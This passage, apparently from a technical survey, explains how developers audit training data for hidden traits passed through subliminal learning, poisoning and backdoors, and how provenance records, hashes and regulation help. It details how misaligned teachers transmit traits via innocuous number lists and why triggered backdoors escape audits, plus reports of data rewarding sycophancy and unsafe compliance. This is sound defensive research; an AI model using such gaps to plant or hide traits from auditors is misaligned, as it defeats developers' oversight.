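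But this reassurance applies only to signals that no efficient test can find, which is a much stronger condition than passing the audits a developer has run. The number lists from the owl-loving teacher passed every check that Cloud and colleagues tried, and students learned the preference anyway. Training a student did reveal the signal. This test is efficient in the mathematical sense, but for a large model it may cost far more than any audit a developer would normally pay for, so a signal can escape every affordable audit and still affect the model.

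The guarantee also covers only the difference between a model's marked and unmarked text. If the teacher is misaligned, even its unmarked text may pass that misalignment to a student trained on it, and the guarantee does not rule this out.

The argument also does not cover behaviour that appears only in response to a secret input, because a developer who does not know the input cannot test for it. Christ and colleagues mention earlier research that used cryptography to build undetectable backdoors into neural networks. In that research, the attacker controls how the model is made. Someone who only supplies data has much less control, so the research does not show that ordinary training could plant such a backdoor.

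## Audits of the dataset as a whole

Undetectable watermarks show that no feasible audit can find every pattern in a dataset. But few people hide patterns with cryptography, and a developer can look for other patterns with an aggregate audit, which examines the dataset as a whole rather than one example at a time. These audits differ mainly in what the developer must already have: trusted data for comparison, a trait to look for, the teacher's parameters, or enough computing power to train a trial model.

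### Comparing a dataset with trusted data

A two-sample test checks whether two collections could have come from the same distribution. Comparing their average scores is a simple example, but the developer has to know which score to use. A classifier can search for one instead:

1. Mix the suspect examples with an equal number of reference examples and split the mixture in half.
2. Train a classifier on one half to tell which collection each example came from.
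3. Count how often it is right on the other half.

If the two collections have the same distribution, the classifier can do no better than chance, so its accuracy on m held-out examples will be about 50%, with a standard error of 0.5/√m.

Suppose such a test compares the employer's 1,000 lopsided hiring records with 1,000 fair ones. Without being told to count hires by group, the classifier can learn to guess "suspect" for the first group's hires and the second group's rejections, which makes it right 57.5% of the time. That accuracy is too low to judge any single record reliably, but on 1,000 held-out records it is 4.7 standard errors above chance.

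The classifier will also use any other difference between the two collections. If the fair records come from a year when more applicants had degrees, it will learn to use degrees to tell the collections apart, and a fair dataset will fail the test. With text, a difference in topic, spelling or average length is enough to cause the same failure. A large harmless difference can also hide a small harmful one, because a classifier that is right 99% of the time from spelling alone can improve very little by learning anything else. The developer can match the collections on topic, length and other known differences, but not on differences nobody has thought of.

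A matching dataset for comparison is easier to get when a model wrote the data, because the developer can have the same model answer the same prompts without the suspect instruction. Even then, a difference between the two datasets may be harmless. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* proves that, under mild conditions, any two different system prompts give a model different output distributions. A teacher told to be polite will therefore write slightly different lists of numbers from one given no instruction, and a large enough sample will reveal the difference.

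A clean result rules out only differences that the classifier could learn and that the sample was large enough to show. For the faint shift of 0.02 standard deviations, even the best possible classifier needs about 390,000 held-out examples to score five standard errors above chance. If 250 documents in 100 million are bad, they can raise its accuracy by at most about one part in 800,000, which is too little for any realistic test to detect.

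### What preference data rewards

Preference data comes with its own reference data, since it pairs each preferred answer with a rejected answer to the same prompt. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used this to predict what a dataset will teach. They ran the answers through a model and broke its activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that finds thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They then grouped related features into concepts and grouped the examples by subject. For each concept and subject they calculated

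Δ = (average of u inside the subject) − (average of u outside it)

where u measures how much more often the concept appears in the preferred answer than in the rejected one. The subtraction removes differences that run through the whole dataset. For example, preferred answers may be longer, and longer answers activate more features of every kind. If refusals are 4 percentage points rarer in preferred answers generally but 20 points rarer when the request is unsafe, Δ for refusals is about −16 points.

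Bhalla and colleagues applied the method to Dolci, a widely used public dataset, then trained Llama 3.1 on it to check their predictions. The predicted changes explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes for concepts that changed across the whole dataset, and 58% for changes specific to one kind of prompt. Many of those kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data.

The audit also found problems that nobody had planted. In some Dolci examples, the preferred response complied with an unsafe request, and the model refused fewer harmful requests after training. Other examples rewarded flattering replies to speculative physics questions, or answers on sensitive topics that were full of web links, almost all of them invented. These findings are better evidence that audits are worth running than the discovery of problems planted as a test.

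Finding a problem did not always lead to a fix. When the researchers removed examples of objectionable fan fiction, the model still became somewhat more likely to write it. They found many more such examples in the data from an earlier stage of training, and suspect that related preference examples strengthened what the model had learned at that stage. Auditing one dataset reveals little about how it will combine with the others, and the audit covers only concepts that the autoencoder has features for.

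### Screening for known traits

If the developer can name the trait, they can look for it directly. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as malice or sycophancy. The developer collects answers that show the trait and answers that do not, and subtracts the average activations of the second set from those of the first. To screen a dataset of n prompts x with answers y, the developer can then calculate

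score = (1/n) · Σ v · [a(xᵢ, yᵢ) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ′)]

where v is the persona vector, a stands for the model's activations, and y′ is an ordinary answer to the same prompt. A high score means that the dataset's answers lean towards the trait.

Runjin Chen and others introduced this kind of screening in 2025, proposing to use persona vectors to flag suspicious datasets before training. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), they found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then showed the corresponding trait. The vectors can also help identify the individual examples responsible, and *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that combining them with estimates of how each example's gradient affects the trait is more accurate. But rejecting examples by their individual scores is still per-example filtering and has the same limits.

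A screen of this kind needs a list of traits, and building a vector for each one takes work. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that a full search for the best layer and strength takes about 13 GPU-hours per trait. In 6 of the 106 trait-model combinations it examined, the model refused to write the examples of bad behaviour needed to build the vector.

The score also does not depend on how the developer will train the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that LoRA training on insecure code moved a 32-billion-parameter model towards a misaligned persona, while full fine-tuning on the same data, from the same starting parameters, did not. A screen based only on the data and the untrained model must give both runs the same score.

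Forecasts for a whole dataset can also guide the removal of individual examples. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested this on 1,000 ordinary conversations that had passed content moderation. Fine-tuning on the set cleaned with the forecaster added the least misalignment in all four models, though an ordinary classifier did equally well in one. Deleting half the data at random gave the worst result in three of the four, so removing data does not always make fine-tuning safer. On a second, more open-ended test, the forecaster's advantage was within the margin of error.

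### Simulating the effect of training

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict a dataset's effect without a vector for the trait. They ran the untrained model over the examples, averaged its activations at the last token of each, and added a multiple of that average to the activations while the model answered test questions. This took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning. They tried it on four datasets that each favoured one thing without obvious references to it, and compared the predictions with how often Qwen3-14B actually named that thing after training:

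| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method was close for pandas and the UK. It got the direction right for Reagan but missed most of the change, and it was completely wrong about New York. Training on ordinary data also cut New York's share, to 0.8%, so the fall probably came from fine-tuning in general rather than from the bias in the data. Wang and colleagues tried several multiples of the average and used the best result as their prediction. This may make the method look more accurate than it is, since a developer would have to choose a multiple without knowing the answer. They also did not test mixtures of biased and normal data, which a developer would usually have.

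Average activations do not seem to help with the number lists from the owl experiments. Hadley and Gultepe compared 512 lists from a teacher with a favourite animal with 512 lists from the same model without one, and the difference in average activations had no relation to the animal. They then averaged the gradients of the loss on each list with respect to the activations. When a steering vector had created the teacher's preference, the average gradient lined up with that vector, clearly in Gemma and more weakly in Llama. A plausible reason is that activations reflect what the model is reading, which is only a list of numbers either way, while gradients reflect how the model would have to change to make that list more likely.

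This is still far from a usable audit. Neither activations nor gradients revealed anything when a system prompt had created the preference, as in the original owl experiment. Even in the successful cases, the researchers already had the right vector to compare with the gradient, and they say they probably would not have identified the animal without it.

### Recovering the teacher's instruction

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* gets around that problem when the trait came from an instruction. Instead of adjusting the model's parameters to fit the data, it searches for the system prompt that makes the data most probable. Let s* be the teacher's real prompt and s any candidate. The average loss on the teacher's answers is then

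L(s) = constant + D(s*, s)

where D is the relative entropy between the answers the model would give under the two prompts. Only the real prompt brings it down to zero, so with unlimited data and a perfect search the real prompt would win.

Nobody can search every possible prompt, so the method, SALVE, first uses gradient descent to adjust a "soft prompt", a set of 128 vectors that replace the system prompt's words. It then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt and builds the reply sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best fit the data. On number lists from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, the recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. A language model that read examples and proposed prompts did not name it in any of 20 runs.

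SALVE generally still named the animal when the researchers diluted the lists with unrelated numbers, as long as the mixture still changed a student's preferences. On preference data selected to encourage sycophancy or misalignment, at least one of three runs recovered a revealing prompt for almost every model, while randomly selected data almost always gave generic prompts. SALVE was much less reliable when a steering vector had created the teacher's preference. In about a third of those runs, the search found a prompt that named the animal but selected another that fitted the data better.

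The prompts can also include invented details. One that encouraged flattery also mentioned being "very judgmental about carbs". A single prompt can probably describe only a dataset's main effects, so a clean result on a large mixed dataset would be weak evidence. But this method is the best answer so far to the objection that an auditor must know what trait to look for, at least for data from a prompted teacher.

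### Coverage

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, by Tamas Madl, tests a screen that builds on the theorem about imitation. The theorem leaves open how much of a student's training step goes in the teacher's direction. Madl calls that quantity coverage:

coverage = cos(d₀, û_T)

where d₀ is the student's first update on the teacher's data, and û_T is the direction in which training had moved the teacher from their shared starting point. In the earlier example with two parameters, the teacher moved by (1, 1) and the student's first step was (−0.2, 0.6), so coverage is 0.45. Had the student trained on the input (1, 1) instead, its step would have pointed straight at the teacher, with a coverage of 1. Calculating coverage requires no student training, but it does require the teacher's parameters, which a developer who has only downloaded a dataset will not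 have.

Madl first tried it on the small digit network, in which a student learns to classify digits by copying purposeless outputs on random noise. Across 54 kinds of noise, the rank correlation between coverage and the student's accuracy was about 0.95. The size of the first update did not usefully predict accuracy. Madl also predicted the accuracy for five new kinds of noise before training any students on them. One was noise with only fine detail, which Madl had expected to teach the student little. Coverage predicted an accuracy of 81.5%, and the student reached 82.5%.

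The screen did not carry over consistently to pretrained language models. Madl gave teachers a preference for a particular word and left that word out of the student's training loss. A worthless screen would score a case with transfer above a case without it 50% of the time. This screen did so 99.7% of the time in the digit network and 94% of the time for Pythia-1B, but 49% of the time for a Qwen model. With a threshold that wrongly flagged a fifth of the harmless Qwen cases, coverage missed 70% of the harmful ones.

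Madl explains this by describing three regimes in which traits pass between models by different routes. In the digit network, the trait passes through the inner layers, whose workings depend on the random starting parameters, so alignment with the teacher matters. In a pretrained language model, a preference for one word depends on the output layer, where related words have similar representations. Independently trained models develop similar output layers, so the preference can pass between models with different starting parameters. In the third regime, a conditional behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's false claims, passes through the inner layers of a pretrained model. Coverage was slightly positive for this behaviour but barely varied from case to case, so no threshold could separate safe cases from unsafe ones.

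Madl also distinguishes three standards for a screen. It is predictive if its scores correlate with transfer, and mechanistic if it measures something that transfer depends on. It is deployable only if it has a fixed threshold with a known miss rate for traits nobody has identified, possibly in a different model. Coverage was both predictive and mechanistic in the digit network, but only predictive in Pythia. When Madl trained a student from a different starting point, coverage fell from 0.29 to 0.07, yet slightly more of the preference transferred. A developer who trusted the low score would have approved the data. No screen Madl tried on pretrained models was deployable.

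### Training a trial model

The most direct audit is to train a model on the dataset and test it, since the dataset's safety depends on the model it produces. Proportions, correlations and faint regularities in the data all affect the trial model, even if no one knows how to measure them there. Access to the trained model also helped the AI auditor that Egler and colleagues tested.

The trial has to resemble the real training run, which makes it expensive. Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents contains 250 bad ones and the developer trains on a 1% sample to save money. The sample will contain two or three of them, far too few to plant a backdoor that the full set would plant. Cheaper training methods can also give misleading results. LoRA and full fine-tuning, for example, had different effects on the misaligned persona. Small details can matter too. In the SALVE experiments, two Llama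 models acquired almost no preference from number lists until the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt.

Even if a trial model is faithful, its tests can miss misbehavior. If it behaves well on all 3,000 test prompts, the developer can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on fewer than 0.1% of prompts like those. A backdoored model can meet that standard and still misbehave every time its trigger appears, since the test prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger.

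Some of the conditions that trigger misalignment are easier to guess than others. *Knowingly Wrong* cites experiments in which several common remedies, such as adding harmless data, produced a model that passed general tests but was still misaligned on prompts that resembled its training data. A developer should therefore write some of the test prompts in the style of the dataset, including its formatting and unusual phrases.

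Looking inside the trial model can give an earlier warning than behavioural tests. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports training models on 6,000 examples, with different proportions of bad answers. Behavioural tests revealed broad misalignment only once somewhere between 25% and 75% of the answers were bad, but an internal feature linked to a "toxic persona" was already more active at 5%. But that feature was known in advance. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared four interpretability techniques on models with planted quirks. It found that their performance was generally limited, depended on extras such as a clean model for comparison, and varied a lot with how the researchers had planted the quirk.

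### Several trial models from one teacher

One trial model mixes everything it learned from the data. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, separate a hidden trait from useful skills by training several. One teacher writes datasets for different tasks, such as summarising news and continuing lists of numbers, and each dataset trains its own copy of the same model. If the teacher has a trait that affects everything it writes, the trait should change every copy in much the same way, while skills should vary from task to task. The method, called STIFLE, estimates the trait's direction as

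û ∝ S⁻¹ · Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change in the parameters and S describes how much the changes vary between copies. In effect, it divides the average change by the variance. Suppose that the copies move 5 units on average in the direction of some skill, with a standard deviation of 2.5, and 1 unit in the direction of the trait, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average change points mostly towards the skill. After the division, the skill scores 5/6.25 = 0.8 and the trait 1/0.01 = 100.

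Egan and colleagues tested this with ten tasks and teacher models that preferred particular animals. When they amplified the direction to find out what it represented, the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. Removing the right amount of the direction suppressed the preference with little loss of skill, even for a task they had left out when estimating the direction.

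The calculation always returns some direction, even when the teacher has no hidden trait, so the developer still has to interpret it. A harmless habit that affects all the teacher's writing, such as using short sentences, would presumably also show up. The researchers call STIFLE a screening procedure and do not treat its output as a certificate. They tested it on one model with LoRA training and left open whether it works for traits that appear only under certain conditions, such as backdoors.

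### Running many audits at once

| Audit | What the developer needs | What a clean result supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier against reference data | Trusted data that is alike in every other way | The two sets differ little in ways the classifier can learn | A few bad examples in a large set |
| Features of preference data | A sparse autoencoder, and preferred and rejected answers | No strong reward for the concepts examined | Concepts without a feature; effects of other datasets |
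| Persona vectors | A list of traits and a vector for each | The data does not lean towards those traits | Unlisted traits; effects of the training method |
| Average gradients | The suspected trait's vector | Very little | Traits that came from a system prompt |
| SALVE | The model that will train on the data | No one instruction explains the data well | Minor effects in a mixed dataset |
| Coverage | The teacher's parameters and a shared starting point | Little transfer in a small network; nothing in a language model | Traits carried by the output layer |
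| Trial model | A realistic training run | Good behaviour on prompts like those tested | Behaviour that needs an unknown trigger |
| STIFLE | Several datasets from one teacher | No trait that affects all of them alike | Traits that depend on context |

Since each audit misses something different, a careful developer will run several, which increases the chance of a false alarm. Twenty independent audits that each have a 5% false-alarm rate will raise at least one alarm on 64% of clean datasets. The simplest way to keep the overall rate to 5% is to divide it by the number of audits, which allows each of the twenty a false-alarm rate of 0.25%.

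A single audit can also contain many tests. If a developer sorted a preference dataset into 300 subjects and 300 concepts, there would be 90,000 comparisons, and about 240 would exceed three standard errors by chance. Bhalla and colleagues keep a result only if it has the same sign in both halves of the data. This removes effects that come from a few extreme examples in one half, but it does little to protect against chance. A comparison that reaches three standard errors by chance will have the same sign in both halves 99.7% of the time, because a result that large usually requires chance deviations in the same direction in both halves. It is safer to choose the interesting comparisons in one half and test them in the other. Bhalla and colleagues also used a better check, which was to train the model and look for the effects in its behavior.

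Dividing the risk requires knowing each test's false-alarm rate, which a developer may not know for a complicated audit. Madl
 measured the rate on clean models instead. To find hidden word preferences in finished students, Madl scanned a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens for the one whose probability had risen most suspiciously, then ran the same scan on 30 clean students to see how suspicious the worst token looks when nothing is wrong. With a threshold that only the top 5% of the clean results would exceed, the false-alarm rate was 6.7%, and the scan identified nearly all the students with a planted preference. A developer could calibrate a set of dataset audits the same way, by running all of them on datasets known to be clean and recording the most extreme result each time. But 30 clean datasets are too few to set a threshold for false alarms much rarer than one in 30.

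The same scan could not pinpoint conditional behaviours, and none of the audits Madl tried on the finished model caught a policy that depended on a trigger. Different audits can therefore miss the same problem, which makes passing several of them less reassuring. If five audits each catch 60% of bad datasets and their misses are independent, only about 1% of bad datasets get past all five. If all five miss the same 40%, then 40% get through, the same as with one audit.

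## Audits of where the data came from

Instead of running more audits on a dataset's contents, a developer can find out who or what produced the data.

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the published version of the owl study, students trained on number lists from a misaligned teacher gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with under 1% for students of two well-behaved teachers. The same filter had checked all 10,000 examples in each dataset. Any single list could have come from any of the three teachers, but an auditor with a record of which model wrote each dataset could have told the datasets apart immediately.

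The paper therefore recommends that safety evaluations examine where models and data came from and how developers made them. A model may be misaligned before its alignment training is finished, and data it writes at that stage could affect later models even if the finished version behaves well.

### What a provenance record contains

A provenance record is a log of where data came from and what people or programs have done to it since. A useful record for model-written data has six parts.

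1. The source, which may be a web address, a company, a person or a model.
2. The time of capture, when the developer saved a copy. Web pages change, and a page saved in 2015 can't contain text from a model released in 2025.
3. A cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from the file. Changing one character produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one.
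4. A digital signature. The supplier signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that hash.
5. The generating model and its ancestors, each identified by a hash of its parameters, along with the data that trained them.
6. Every transformation, such as filtering, translation or the removal of duplicates, with hashes of the file before and after.

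The fifth part has to include the system prompt. The owl-loving teacher and its control were the same model with different instructions, so the model's name alone would not distinguish their lists. If the developer used reinforcement learning, the record should also name any model that scored the answers, because such a model can pass on a trait through its scores.

A supplier can cover a dataset of a million examples with one signature. A program hashes each example, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until only one hash, called the root, is left. The supplier signs the root. To prove that a particular example belongs to the dataset, the supplier has to reveal about 20 other hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed putting the details of the training procedure in the same structure, so that a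 verifier could check all or part of a training run.

### A dataset traced back through two models

Suppose a developer wants to fine-tune an open model, M, on 50,000 maths solutions from a supplier. Every solution is correct, and an audit of the dataset has found nothing. The supplier provides these records:

| Item | What it is | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset 3 | 50,000 maths solutions | Model B |
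| Model B | A maths tutor | M, fine-tuned on dataset 2 |
| Dataset 2 | 20,000 explanations of school science | Model A |
| Model A | A coding assistant | M, fine-tuned on dataset 1 |
| Dataset 1 | 6,000 answers to programming questions | A public forum |

The developer first checks that the file's hash matches the one the supplier signed, then follows the hashes back from model B to dataset 1. There, a reviewer finds undisclosed security flaws in many of the programming answers. Training on such answers can make a model broadly misaligned. Reading the science explanations and maths solutions would not have revealed the flaws, because neither contains any code. Model A, model B and the developer's own student also share the same starting point, M, and traits pass most easily between models that do.

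The records show the developer what to look for, and most audits of a dataset require that information in advance. They do not prove that any misalignment survived two rounds of training, but the developer can test models A and B for misalignment and screen dataset 3 for that trait. Discarding the solutions and having a teacher with a clean history write new ones may take less work.

If the record had named only model B, a maths tutor with a good reputation, the search would have ended there. Complete records also help if somebody discovers the flaws a year later, because the supplier can identify every dataset and model derived from dataset 1 and warn the people using them.

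Records of sources also make it possible to group examples by contributor and run a pooled test on each group.

### Hashes against later changes

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. The image at an address may have changed since the dataset's maintainers looked at it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and others recommended that maintainers publish a hash of each original image so developers can discard any download that doesn't match. The maintainers of six large datasets did so, and the researchers added a hash check to the most widely used download program.

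Checking each image against its original hash is reliable but discards a lot of data. Carlini and colleagues compared a dataset of 3.3 million images, first downloaded in 2018, with what was at the same addresses in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million had the original hash, so a developer who required an exact match would have lost 62% of the available images. Many of the rejected images were probably harmless, because resizing or recompressing an image is enough to change its hash. Some hashes ignore small changes, but the researchers concluded that these would not provide meaningful protection.

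A hash also fixes the data as it was when the hash was calculated, including any malicious edits. For sources that change constantly, such as Wikipedia, it helps to wait before making the copy permanent. Carlini and colleagues estimated that if Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day instead of five minutes and applied the corrections its moderators made in that time, it would catch 90% of malicious edits instead of 50%.

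### Proof of training data

Even a perfect record of a dataset does not show that a particular model trained on it. A developer could publish one dataset and use another. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked out how an outside verifier could check. The developer hands over the data, the training code and the checkpoints saved during training. For an example d and a checkpoint W, the verifier calculates

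M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out data) − (loss on d)

M is high when the checkpoint predicts d better than it predicts similar text it has never seen. On average, M was highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d, then fell gradually. If the declared data produced the checkpoints, these peaks should appear in the declared order.

The developer must also use the dataset's hash to set the model's starting parameters and the order of the examples. Changing one character of the data would change the whole order, which makes it very hard to invent a second dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.

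Testing 1% of the examples this way takes about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. The verifier also has to repeat any stretches of training that look suspicious. In experiments on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the method could detect when a developer had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data in one stretch. Undeclared additions are harder to detect because the verifier can't test the model's memory of examples nobody has disclosed. Large additions can still show up as an unusually big change in the parameters.

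Choi and colleagues' method misses small additions to the training data, and they say it cannot yet detect an inserted backdoor. If 250 documents are enough to plant one, a check that detects a discrepancy of 5% is far too coarse. The 2020 proposal relied on repeated training runs giving exactly the same model, which would expose any change. In practice, random variation in the hardware makes every run slightly different, so the verifier has to tolerate small discrepancies. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the model writes the data during training.

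Records can also be wrong without anyone intending to deceive. Researchers often use an open model called pythia-2.8b-deduped to study how training works. According to its documentation, the developers removed duplicates from its training data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found very strong evidence, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, that the developers had trained it on the version with duplicates.

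### Finding a model's ancestors

Kuditipudi and colleagues designed their test mainly to detect whether one model descends from another. Models retain recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones, and traces of this order survive fine-tuning. Because developers normally shuffle their data, an unrelated model should not assign higher probability to the examples that came late in the original model's training run. The test therefore measures the correlation between an example's position in that run and the probability the suspect model assigns to it.

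The correlations are tiny, between about 0.001 and 0.1, but pooling many examples makes them detectable. With a million examples, the standard error is about 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard errors from zero. The researchers tested over 40 fine-tuned models, and for all but six the p-value was at most about 1 in 100 million. In the three weakest cases among the Pythia models, fine-tuning had badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The test's false-alarm rate is known exactly, whatever the data contains. But only someone who knows the original order of the data can run the test, and few companies publish that order.

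An auditor without that information can compare how models behave. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave the same random prompts to a suspect model, its possible parent and a set of unrelated "control" models, then counted how often each of the others produced the same next token as the suspect. Suppose the possible parent agrees with the suspect on 620 of 1,000 prompts, and the closest control agrees with it on 500. The difference is about 5.4 standard errors, which is strong evidence that the suspect is unusually similar to the possible parent.

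On two collections with over 600 models in total, 90% to 95% of the relationships reported by Nikolić and colleagues' test were real, and the test found 80% to 90% of the real ones. It can be wrong even when the statistics are right, because two similar models are not always related by descent. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a parent and its fine-tuned child. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody had tried to disguise a model's ancestry.

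Researchers have since made such tests cheaper and, when the auditor can look inside the model, more accurate. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) examined 165 models available through a commercial service, using only the first token of each answer. It assigned 59.5% of them to the right family, compared with 18.4% by chance. When checking whether a model was the one advertised, the test could be set so that its false-alarm and miss rates were both 7.3%. With about a hundred queries, the error rate was still below 11%. The test could not distinguish one company's "flagship" model from an open Qwen model.

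*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) used the internal direction associated with refusing requests to match 76 derived models to six base families, and all 76 matches were correct. But the method always picked the closest of the six, so this result does not show how well it would recognise a model from a seventh. *modelDNA* (2026) compares samples of the models' parameters and had no false positives on a population of models generated for the test. It also introduces a harder benchmark of 15 real models, with ancestry taken from the publishers' documents rather than the parent labels on model-sharing sites, because the tool is meant to check those labels.

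### Finding the author of a text

A developer who has only a dataset must infer its source from the text. A watermark can help if the company that made the model used one and the developer has access to a detector. Otherwise, the developer has to rely on style. A classifier in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) identified which of five chatbots wrote an answer 97.1% of the time, and shuffling the words barely reduced its accuracy.

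In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of eight models from different families had written a text. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance, but accuracy fell to 56% after the researchers paraphrased the texts and removed formatting and punctuation. Accuracy was only 36% when the models had been asked to rewrite a passage and 39% when they had to combine several sources, because such tasks leave less room for a model's own style. Lists of numbers leave even less room. The researchers also found it hard to distinguish versions of one Llama model that differed only slightly in the strength of their fine-tuning.

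The classifier had to choose from a known list of candidates. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction by asking leading models who had written each text. The texts came from 34 models made by 11 companies. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 35% of those from other companies. It could hardly ever name the exact model, and did so for only one of the 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

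Trait transfer depends on exactly which model wrote the data. Two versions of Claude may have very different dispositions, and knowing that Anthropic made the model would not tell a developer which version it was.

*Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) treats attribution as a test on a whole collection of outputs, some of which may come from another model. As in other pooled tests, this should reduce random errors, but it does not reduce systematic ones. Fable and two other models attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 to Claude. Collecting more of K3's texts would only make an auditor more confident in the wrong answer. K3 may have picked up Claude's style by training on Claude's answers.

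### Signed data can still be bad

A valid signature proves that somebody with the key signed a particular file, not that the file is safe. An honest company may validly sign data from a teacher model it does not know is misaligned. A record of where the data came from still makes a recall possible once the fault is known, but by then developers may have trained models on the data.

The people who keep the records may also be careless or compromised. The defences that Carlini and colleagues proposed assume that everyone who maintains, edits or downloads a dataset is honest. To rely less on that assumption, the researchers suggest public logs of what each dataset contains, similar to the logs that browsers use to check websites' security certificates. With such logs, a maintainer could not give different customers different versions without someone noticing, but the logs would not reveal that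 a dataset had been bad from the start.

An employee with access to the signing key can make bad data look official. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, considers this threat among others and recommends that AI companies track all training data in records that nobody can secretly alter. It also advises extra caution with data produced midway through training, because an insider could use the unfinished model to create harmful data that looks innocuous. Companies should add such data only after someone has vetted its origin. Requiring two people to sign would also help, though not if they were working together or both trusted the same faulty report.

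The largest gap is that most web text has no record of its origin. A developer can record when and where a program copied a page, but usually not who wrote it or whether they used AI. Carlini and colleagues point out that there is no trusted copy of the web to compare a dataset with, and suggest trusting material more when it appears on many separate sites. This is weak protection against someone who controls many sites.

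AI detectors can fill part of the gap. Desai and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written texts. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was about as accurate and cost $27 per 1,000 documents, so checking 100 million documents would cost about $2.7 million. A large company could afford this and then apply stricter checks to the AI-written part. It still would not know which model had written most of that part, or with what instructions.

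### Rules and guidance at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed data requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants. Article 10 requires providers to have procedures covering where their data came from and how they prepared it. They must also examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and the data must have suitable statistical properties for the people the system will affect. Approving each of an employer's 1,000 hiring records individually would not be enough to meet this standard. Article 15 requires measures against data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components, "where appropriate", but does not specify whether providers should check examples, datasets or origins.

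Neither article applies yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 53 already requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, though they have until August 2027 to do so for models released before August 2025. In the European Commission's template, providers list the main datasets, the most heavily used web domains and the models that generated synthetic data. They must also keep more detailed documentation, including the type and provenance of the data, for regulators who request it.

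The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. For poisoning, it discusses cleaning the data, using training methods that tolerate some bad examples, and checking downloads against published hashes. It provides a common vocabulary but does not require anyone to use these defences.

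*AI Data Security* (2025), published by the US National Security Agency, other US agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, puts more emphasis on where data comes from. It advises organisations to use reliable sources, track provenance in a signed log that allows additions but no changes, and verify hashes and signatures. It also recommends looking for anomalies and cleaning the data before training. This guidance is voluntary too.

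| Rule or guidance | Binding at the end of 2026? | Single examples | Whole dataset | Origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | No, postponed | Free of errors as far as possible | Bias and statistical properties | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 15 | No, postponed | Left to the provider | Left to the provider | Left to the provider |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Yes | No | A general description | The main sources |
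| NIST's taxonomy | No | Describes methods | Describes methods | Describes hash checks |
| *AI Data Security* | No | Cleaning | Anomaly detection | Yes, in most detail |

The only binding requirement in the table would not have revealed the problem with the maths solutions. A public summary might have listed model B as the source of the synthetic data, but the template does not require the name of the model that wrote model B's training data.

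## Training methods that limit what bad examples can do

Developers can use filters, audits and provenance records to find bad data before training. They can also assume that some bad examples will get through, and train in a way that limits the damage. Partition aggregation and differential privacy both do this with a mathematical guarantee, without requiring anyone to identify the bad examples.

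### Many models and a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a simple procedure for models that sort inputs into classes.

1. Split the training data into separate parts. A hash of each example's contents decides which part it goes into, so adding or removing one example never moves another.
2. Train one model on each part. The order of the examples and the random seed are fixed, so the same part always produces the same model.
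3. Show each new input to all the models and return the most common answer.

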